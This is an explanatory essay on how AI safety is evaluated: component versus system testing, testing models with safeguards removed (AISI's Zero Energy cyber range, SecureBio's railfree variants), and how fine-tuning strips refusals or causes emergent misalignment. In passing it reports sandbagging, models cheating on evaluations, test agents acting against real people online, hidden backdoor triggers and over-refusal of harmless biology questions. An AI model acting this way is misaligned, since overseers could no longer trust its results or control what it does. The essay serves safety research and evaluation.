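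Even so, they want to connect the two kinds of work. An upstream test might find that a model does badly on data unlike its training data. An engineer using the model in a self-driving car could then ask specific questions, such as whether German road signs have the same meanings and sizes as French ones. The York group's proposed safety case has separate modules for the general model, any version trained for a specific purpose, the complete system and its ethics. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) develops this whole-system approach. Regulators could divide the work similarly, with a maritime agency assessing AI that plans ships' voyages and a national AI regulator watching for failures that would affect every kind of transport at once.

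### Three kinds of harm

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for the phishing email, where the harm depends on context. But the model is limited by missing context, and a filter outside the model that reads the same email lacks that context too. Monitoring an account works better because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests together, perhaps alongside an attack that has already happened. The defence should go where someone can obtain the missing context, so "outside the model" is too loose a description of its place.

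The model sometimes does have the context. A model working as an agent might receive the list of targets, the email and the fake login page in a single job, which is plenty of reason to refuse. An attacker can split the job into innocent-looking pieces, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but this takes some skill, so refusal training could still stop people who lack it.

Complete instructions for building a weapon are different, because most of the harm is in the text itself. Few people have a legitimate need for them, so a model can refuse without knowing who is asking, and step 3 of the argument fails. Narayanan and Kapoor did not list weapon instructions among their exceptions. They argued that the information is already online and that the laboratory work is the real obstacle, but that is a claim about how much help a model adds, and it dates from early 2024. A model that could troubleshoot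 laboratory work would help with the parts they considered hard.

Their point about general biology questions has held up better. Anthropic's decision to loosen Claude Fable 5's biology blocks fits their warning about refusing innocuous requests like "an overzealous censor". A developer can write a fairly clear rule against explicit weapon instructions, but not one that covers every question a weapon maker might ask.

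When anyone can download a model's weights, the developer controls neither the filters nor the user accounts, so it has few places to intervene other than the model itself. In *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, Mulligan, Marda and Wang (2026) find many of the criticisms of model-centred governance compelling, but they cite research suggesting that removing dangerous material from the training data may be highly effective against some harms from open models.

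The argument that safety is not a property of the model is weakest for harmful tendencies in the weights, such as a habit of deceiving users or exceeding instructions. In these cases nobody is hiding context from the model, and the user's request may be reasonable. Singhal (2026) believes that current safety work concentrates too much on models, but in *The Conscience Fallacy* he explains why such flaws are still serious. In most institutions several people handle an important decision and one can catch another's mistake, whereas a flaw in a model's weights reaches every product built on that model at once, unless something downstream catches it.

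If a hospital, a bank and an airline each use a different model, and each model has an independent 1% chance of the same serious flaw, the chance that all three have it is one in a million. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in 100. Engineers call this kind of shared failure a common-mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues warn that it can also occur when one AI system checks another. Two supposedly different models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations.

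Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024 that their argument applied less strongly outside misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology* they extended it, placing the main defence against misaligned AI, which acts against its developer's or user's intentions, downstream as well. Organisations would give a system important work only after it had proved reliable on less important work, and the security measures that stop human attackers would also limit a misaligned model. The AI Futures Project disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejecting the thesis that control is enough without alignment. The disagreement depends largely on whether a model could behave well during its trial period and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on, partly by examining the model's internals, which is itself work on the model.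 Downstream controls can limit the damage from a bad tendency, but if it is corrected in the weights, hospitals and banks don't each have to catch it separately.

### Where harm arises, where to intervene and what to test

"Safety is a system property" can be a claim about where harm arises, where to intervene or what to test. The answer to each of these questions depends on the kind of harm.

| Harm | Where it arises | Where to intervene | What to test |
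|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing with a persuasive email | In the attacker's use of the email | Email scanners, browsers, account monitoring | How much the model adds to a complete attack, and whether the defences stop it |
| Weapon instructions | In the text, once it reaches someone able to use it | Training data, refusal training, filters, control of materials | What the model can produce without safeguards, and how well the safeguards work |
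| A harmful tendency in the weights | In the model's behaviour, with effects that depend on the product | Training first, then limits on tools and permissions | The model in many situations, then each product |

A harm that arises in the wider world may still be easiest to prevent in a component, as when a carmaker prevents crashes by fixing faulty brakes. Conversely, a harm in a model's output may be easiest to prevent elsewhere. Mulligan, Marda and Wang give the example of AI-generated sexual images of real people, where the output is itself the harm. Developers can filter the output, but the people who assemble training data can also remove abusive images, payment companies can refuse to serve sites that sell such images, and the law can require platforms to take them down. Mulligan, Marda and Wang would start with a harm and work backwards through everything that contributes to it, rather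 than start with the model and ask what it might do.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes a much harder line, calling claims about a component's safety without a context of use "a dial setting against the abyss". This criticism is right about claims that simply call a model safe. It goes too far if it means that component tests are worthless, because downstream engineers need to know how a component fails before they can work out what its failure would do to the system. Component tests are useful for describing those failures, and safety can be judged once the product's purpose is known.

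*Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that most evaluations mainly test isolated prompts and responses, without the interface or any information about who is asking and why. Even specialist documents can leave it unclear what was tested. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the safety case did not specify whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffolding, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. A language model that can't carry out a secret plan on its own might be able to do so with memory and access to other software.

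Even if safety is not a property of the model, models still need to be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to provide early warning. To do that, testers need to find out what a model can do without its safeguards, because a capable attacker may get past them.

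## Testing the model without its safeguards

A tester who wants to know what a model can do without its safeguards usually needs the developer's help. The developer can switch off the filters around the model, supply a version that was not trained to refuse, or both. The tester then asks the model for things the public product would block, such as a complete attack on a company's network.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

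Safeguards sometimes fail. If a filter misses a request or an attacker finds a new jailbreak, the damage depends on how capable the model is. Someone who steals the weights can do anything with them that a person who downloads published weights can do.

Some people are also allowed to use a model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gives approved security professionals a version of GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model, that refuses fewer hacking requests. The company still monitors how they use it, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

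A developer's own staff usually get a new model before anyone else. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in 2025 that outside testing of GPT-5 ended only after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly within the company. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks before internal use begins. OpenAI monitors its models for misaligned behaviour both internally and in the public service, but monitoring doesn't make a model less capable.

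### Base models, helpful-only models and elicitation

A base model's answers can understate its abilities, even though it has had no refusal training. It was trained to continue text that contains wrong answers as well as right ones, so it may be able to answer a virology question correctly and still produce the mistake that a typical forum user would make.

Testers can partly get around this by placing several solved questions before the new one, which makes a correct answer the most likely continuation. This works reasonably well for exam questions but much less well for breaking into a network, where the model may have to pursue a goal through hundreds of steps, use tools and recover from errors. Developers teach most of those skills in post-training, so a base model's failure at such a task is weak evidence about the finished model.

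A helpful-only model has these skills without the refusals. Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while training it, along with the final release candidate. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, calls such versions "railfree" in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio compared OpenAI's launch candidate with a railfree version of the same checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Using the same checkpoint makes it easier to attribute any difference in the results to the safeguards.

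Refusals can hide much of a model's ability when it is tested with its safeguards on. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two biology tests. On the questions they answered, both outscored a pre-release model that had beaten every other model on those tests.

One way to handle refusals is to leave them out of the score. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 24 of the other 40 right. Its raw score is 24%, but its refusal-corrected score is 60%. Neither number necessarily reflects its ability. If the model mostly refused the hardest questions, 60% overstates how well it would do on the whole test. A helpful-only version attempts nearly all 100 questions, so the tester doesn't have to guess how the model would have done on the ones it refused.

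A model that doesn't refuse requests may still not perform at its best. Elicitation means bringing out its full ability with better prompts, suitable tools, repeated attempts and more computing power. Some testers also fine-tune the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing power changed how capable AI agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve, and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. The developer often knows best how to get good results from its model, which is awkward for an independent tester. SecureBio accepted OpenAI's suggestions on elicitation but kept control of its own methods.

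### What success and failure can prove

A model that completes a dangerous task can do it, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure shows only that the model did not complete the task on that attempt with those tools and that budget.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who made only three attempts would have had a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of seeing no success. After three failures, that tester might have reported that the model could not complete the attack.

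Rarer abilities are easier to miss. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 60% chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row. But an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods for detecting it. Testers also need to check apparent successes, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer left in the test environment has not shown that it can break into anything, so testers have to examine what it did as well as its final score.

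### The Zero Energy test

On December 1, 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test used a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated network where a model can attack without harming anyone. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

In earlier ranges, including The Last Ones, AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told it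 to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave it no further help.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

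The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Even a much lower rate would be alarming, because each attempt costs only $168.

The two Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI was particularly struck by this approach, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

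The token budget probably affected the results. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. AISI had capped many of its earlier runs on The Last Ones at 10 million, and a cap that low would have ended at least half of the successful runs on Zero Energy. The same weights would then have looked much less dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure likewise does not show that it lacks the ability. AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

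Several conditions made the attack easier than one against a well-defended company. A setup error gave the models more access than AISI had intended, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a hardened network once inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately.

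The network also had automatic protection but no active defenders to watch for the attack or respond to it. Fifteen hours might have given a security team plenty of time to notice, but the test can't show whether they would have, or whether the model could have hidden from them.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits. AISI had turned off one set of Windows security features because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. But the models had no internet access or human help. AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

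AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve on it.

The public service differs from the version AISI tested. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and that OpenAI launched the model on November 17 with tighter safeguards on high-risk hacking help. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. They don't show how often the public version would refuse such a job, or how hard it would be for a determined person to get past the refusals. A tester would have to attack the safeguards directly to find out.

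The result does support OpenAI's earlier decision to rate the model's hacking ability as "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tests something close to the second condition, and AISI considers the results consistent with the Critical rating. The rating describes what the model can do, and OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged the safeguards strong enough.

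### Results before and after safeguards

Because neither kind of test can replace the other, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 FAR.AI paper by Bowen and colleagues, argued that companies should publish both, which it calls pre-mitigation and post-mitigation evaluations. It found that most companies reported only one. For example, Anthropic published capability results from "low-refusal" versions of its models without defining the term, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards. OpenAI reported both for o1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

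They demonstrated their proposal on four models that developers have long since replaced. To measure capability, they used chemistry questions related to dangerous knowledge but harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone trying to build a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. A model counted as highly capable if it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly, and as highly compliant if it complied with at least 20% of the dangerous requests.

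| | Low compliance | High compliance |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | o1 | GPT-4o |
| Low capability | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | None |

GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A capability test alone would have made them look equally dangerous. If evaluators had tested only refusals, o1 would have looked like the two weaker models, even though someone who stole its weights and removed its refusals would have a model that was better at chemistry than either of them.

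The results are now out of date, and they were rough even at the time. Bowen and colleagues acknowledged that they chose the thresholds arbitrarily. They also had no access to any model without its safeguards, so they took their "before" score from the public versions. Harmless questions can reveal knowledge that a model would otherwise refuse to give, but they can't test whether it could carry out a long and dangerous task.

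Practice has improved since then, at least at OpenAI. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts for dangerous capabilities and safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) goes further by testing variants of a single checkpoint with different safeguards. In one test, SecureBio examined whether an AI agent would help someone evade the checks that companies make before they manufacture DNA to order.

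As expected, the variants with full production safeguards refused every request, and the railfree variant refused none. Unexpectedly, a variant that kept its refusal training but ran without biological filters refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models in that configuration had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued to help, although the same help might also work for the dangerous sequence.

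SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request without the filters. Testing only the finished product would have missed the problem, because the filters blocked every request and the product scored 100% even though the model's own refusals had almost disappeared. If a jailbreak had got past the filters, the model would have done little to stop it. Testing only the railfree variant would also have missed the problem, because that variant isn't supposed to refuse. Testing only before and after all the safeguards are applied is therefore too coarse when a product has several layers of protection, and testers need to remove the layers one at a time.

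The scores were much closer together after correcting for refusals. On a difficult virology test, the four variants that SecureBio plotted scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. This is consistent with the safeguards changing how often the model refused to answer while leaving its knowledge largely intact.

### What outside testers can use

Developers decide whether outsiders can test a model without its safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, for example to the versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". It makes exceptions if a model is comparable to one already proven safe, or if the company can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute recorded the following access in 2025, partly from companies' survey answers.

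| Company and model | Fullest access for outside testers | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Preview version, filters off | Three to five weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not given |
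| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early snapshots, safeguards not specified | Not given |

It recorded no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Turning off the filters, as Google DeepMind did, is a smaller step than providing a helpful-only model, because the refusal training remains in the weights and can still hide what the model can do.

Full access does not guarantee a good evaluation. Z.ai and xAI reported some of the fullest access in 2025, but in the July 2026 index Z.ai received an F for risk assessment and xAI a D-minus. xAI did not name its testers, so outsiders could not ask them what they had found. OpenAI received a C-plus, the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the index praised its work with a wide range of outside testers.

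Time and quotas limit testers too. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report 18 days later. AISI tested the model for four days. Twelve 15.4-hour runs would have taken nearly eight days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. Google DeepMind and xAI disclosed in 2025 that they capped outside testers' usage of their models, and a tight cap can rule out this kind of test even if the filters are off. SecureBio requires its public reports to list the configurations it could use and state whether its access was insufficient.

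Testing capable models can also endanger people outside the test. Earlier in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its hacking exercises had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The agents took 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its cyber filters, took the other two. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and later tightened the security of its test environments. Wider access to models without safeguards would allow more independent checks, but each new tester would need similar security.

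### The objection that nobody uses the version tested

Members of the public can't use the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested, so they could reasonably ask why the result should concern them. Some of the claims people make from such tests do go too far. A headline about an AI breaking into a company in five hours suggests that any subscriber could make it do so, but Zero Energy provides no evidence of that. Some coverage also compared the five-hour attack with the five months of work on the range. As Thesis9 points out, that compares passing a test with building one, and involves no human attackers.

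But the chance that an attempted misuse succeeds depends on the model as well as the safeguards:

chance of success = chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the model then completes the task

Suppose the safeguards stop 99% of attempts. If the model would complete the task 5% of the time without them, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds. If it would complete the task 95% of the time, about one in 105 does, which is 19 times the rate. A developer therefore can't decide how strong its safeguards need to be until it knows what the model can do without them.

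Capability results for closed models can also give early warning of what open models, which have no enforceable safeguards, may later be able to do. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had roughly the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, anyone could download a model with hacking ability comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra's by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that the gap does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability, so this is only a possibility to prepare for.

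Testing without safeguards is right for decisions that depend on what a model can do when its safeguards are missing. A developer needs such a test before it publishes weights, gives staff broad access to a new model, or decides how much to spend on preventing theft. OpenAI strengthened its security controls before it released GPT-6 Astra because early tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability. Defenders can use the results too. For example, the NCSC responded to Zero Energy by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

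## How fine-tuning changes the risk, and when it makes a new model

A developer that publishes a model's weights also lets other people continue the training. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so even results from tests without safeguards, like those by AISI and SecureBio, may not apply to the new version. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, change its behaviour on subjects the new training never touched, or add abilities the model lacked. A single training run can do all three, and a test may not show which of these changes affected the score.

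### Why training for one task affects others

Fine-tuning often uses example conversations, each with a system prompt s, a user's message u and the answer a that the model should give. If θ stands for the original weights, training searches for a change to them, Δθ, that makes those answers more likely:

minimise Σ −log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ), summed over all the examples

The training loss measures only how well the model fits the examples, whether training changes every weight or only an adapter. If a hospital trains a model on discharge letters, the model will get better at writing them, but nothing in the loss preserves its refusals. They might survive anyway, and the hospital will only know if it tests for them.

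### Losing refusals by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues ran the classic experiment on how fine-tuning affects safety in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then sent each one 330 harmful requests in 11 categories drawn from the two companies' lists of prohibited uses. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that received a 5, the worst grade.

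| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, ordinary instructions and answers | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. The results for Alpaca and Dolly are more worrying for ordinary customers, because both are popular datasets meant to make models more useful, not to remove refusals. A company that fine-tuned a chatbot for high school students could weaken its refusals in the same way without noticing.

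GPT-3.5 Turbo started from a different rate in each row because each dataset had its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training, so a change of prompt can't explain the increases.

They suggested that the model may forget some of its earlier safety training, or that training only on helpful answers may push it towards answering everything. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories that worsened most, so a tester who checked only a few other subjects could have missed much of the damage.

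Mixing refusal examples into the training data helped but didn't fully restore the original behaviour. Adding 250 refusal examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, which is not clearly different from the result with 250.

The exact percentages are of little use for judging current models, and the harmfulness rate mostly measures how readily a model complies with harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo could do much less damage by complying than a 2026 model could. But the experiment showed that a safety result for the original weights does not automatically apply to a fine-tuned version, even if the person doing the fine-tuning means well.

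### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals makes it more willing to help with harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions. Betley and colleagues found this after fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code. On prompts unrelated to programming, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, or argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

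Others have since produced emergent misalignment with many kinds of training data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models, one each for medicine, finance and sports, on 168 prompts outside their training subjects, with eight answers per prompt. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. The finance and sports models also became more inclined towards misaligned answers written by the medical model, each shifting that way on nine of ten questions in a small validation set. This suggests that quite different training data can push models in a similar direction.

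The largest comparison so far supports a more cautious conclusion. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained 104 adapters, one for each combination of eight open models and 13 datasets. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content, with 3,202 test items, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the 13 datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour came from the content of the bad answers, not from fine-tuning itself.

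Their score compares how often a model misbehaved before training, r, with how often it did so afterwards, r′:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. Rises from 0% to 50% and from 50% to 75% both score 0.5, because each is half of the possible increase. This matters for deception, which the models already showed on 46% to 70% of test items before fine-tuning.

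Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, the shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Llama-3.3-70B came second at 0.306, and model size did not predict the ranking. A low average could also include a large change in one behaviour. Gemma-4-31B looked fairly resistant with an average of 0.079, but its shift for deception was 0.425.

Refusal rates changed little, with the average change for a model ranging from a fall of 6.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. A tester who counted only refusals would therefore have missed most of what changed.

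Many studies of emergent misalignment rely on the same eight questions from the original work. Models trained on the insecure-code dataset had a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, but the wider test still found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. The eight questions are a reasonable guide to how much a model has changed overall, but they don't reliably show in what ways it has changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on them, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

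Several of these results are uncertain. Ministral-3-14B also lost 6.7 points of general capability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence rather than misalignment. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, and a second run might give different results. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may mean that the model resists emergent misalignment, or only that it resists that kind of adapter. It has an unusual architecture, and the adapters left an important part of 48 of its 64 layers untouched.

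Nobody has settled why the effects of narrow training spread. One theory is that models already contain something like a villainous character, which the training strengthens. Another is that a model picks up the intent implied by the examples, and a third is that the training process itself causes the spread. Using a small adapter doesn't prevent it. Domingues and colleagues cite work that produced the effect with a single adapter of the smallest possible kind. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the earlier example, such an adapter would hold 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% as many as the original matrix.

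Retesting a fine-tuned model can miss harmful behavior. Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that some remedies for emergent misalignment hide it instead of removing it, so that a model passes the standard tests and misbehaves only in certain contexts. Qi and colleagues had already shown that someone could hide harmful behavior deliberately. One of their models had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% when the same requests included a secret phrase. An auditor who didn't know the phrase would have thought the model was nearly as safe as the original.

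### Who can fine-tune a model

How much these effects matter depends on who does the training and whether anyone else can check it.

| Who fine-tunes | What they control | What the developer can check | Can the developer withdraw the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | Everything | Yes, unless it has published the weights |
| A customer of a hosted service | The training examples and a few settings | The examples, the new model and its use | Yes |
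| Anyone with downloaded weights | Everything | Nothing, unless they share it | No |

In a hosted service, the customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training on its own computers, and the customer gets access to the new model without receiving its weights. The developer has several chances to catch a problem, but in 2023 OpenAI's screening did not stop any of the datasets that Qi and colleagues uploaded. Its general moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 plainly harmful instructions, although GPT-4 classified all 100 as harmful when prompted. Qi and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI before publishing, and its screening may well be better now.

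Better screening still wouldn't solve the problem with Alpaca and Dolly, because ordinary training examples contain nothing for a screener to flag. A hosted provider would have to test the fine-tuned model as well as the training data. It can also keep its usual filters around the new model, which gives some protection if fine-tuning has weakened the refusals.

Governments could require the original developer to do more. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists options such as making the developer monitor modifications, vet customers before letting them fine-tune, or block fine-tuning above a certain amount of computing power. Vetting could keep out people with a record of dangerous modifications. A limit on computing power would do little against the cheapest attacks, because any limit businesses could accept would still allow a 20-cent training job.

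None of these measures works on weights that anyone can download. People who run the weights on their own computers choose what other software to run with them, and can leave out the filters. A developer can publish a good filter with the weights, and a responsible hospital will probably use it, but the developer has no technical way to make anyone else do so and can only forbid removing the filter in the licence.

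For released weights, the unit of evaluation therefore has to include the further training that someone might plausibly do. The earlier formula for capability took the best score among all the systems that someone could build on a model m. With open weights, the search has to cover modified models as well:

φ_open(m, c) ≈ max φ(s), taken over every s in S(m′), for every m′ that training can reach from m at a cost of c or less

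Choosing the cost c is difficult. If it is too low, the test leaves out serious attackers, but if it is high enough, an attacker could train a dangerous model from scratch and would not need the released one.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own open model

OpenAI had to choose such a limit before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment of open weights should include the modifications that a malicious party could feasibly make. OpenAI therefore made some of these modifications to the larger model and kept the results private.

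*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best training methods.

OpenAI first gave the model further training, after which it refused close to 0% of unsafe requests but kept its general abilities. OpenAI then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

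Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and from better use of a web browser, so not all of it reflects new knowledge. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that.

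Hacking performance barely improved. The model had never refused the hacking exercises, so removing refusals could not uncover any hidden ability, and web access rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble with tools, which extra training on hacking exercises did not fix. On the simulated networks, no version of the model succeeded without hints.

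Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, another OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", its threshold for serious concern, in both biology and hacking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal biology test, did worse on the others, and was no better at hacking. It was at most a small advance in biology over other open models. OpenAI took this as support for releasing the weights.

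The experiment is a good example for others to follow, but its findings depend on how thoroughly OpenAI searched. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple and more pretraining might have added further knowledge. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models. Those might have improved too, in which case the extra risk from gpt-oss would be smaller than it looked.

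A deeper weakness of comparing new open models with existing ones is that if each is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend looking at absolute risk too. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level. Leading open models are now only months behind closed ones at hacking, so the reassuring result for gpt-oss should not be applied to its successors.

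### Building in ignorance

Refusal training is easy to undo because the dangerous knowledge is usually still in the weights. In 2023, Jain and colleagues compared fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around a model's abilities. The wrapper hides an ability, and a little more training brings it back. If that is right, a sturdier defence would keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and saw 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from everything. For the others, a filter removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. (This filter cleans the training data, unlike the filters that surround a finished product.)

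The filter worked in two stages. The first searched each document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and passed documents with fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of the main training data using very little computing power. In the second stage, a small trained classifier determined which of the remaining documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the first stage had flagged. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

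To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions on subjects close to bioweapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the four-option questions, so they removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

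O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this better than any of the alternatives. Earlier defences, which developers add after pretraining, had typically failed within several hundred steps, and often much sooner. One of them, circuit breaking, is meant to scramble a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working even when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change under the same training.

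Filtering the training data did not protect the models when an attacker supplied the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason. A model with web search might therefore find what its training left out. Circuit breaking helped when the models were given the passage, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text.

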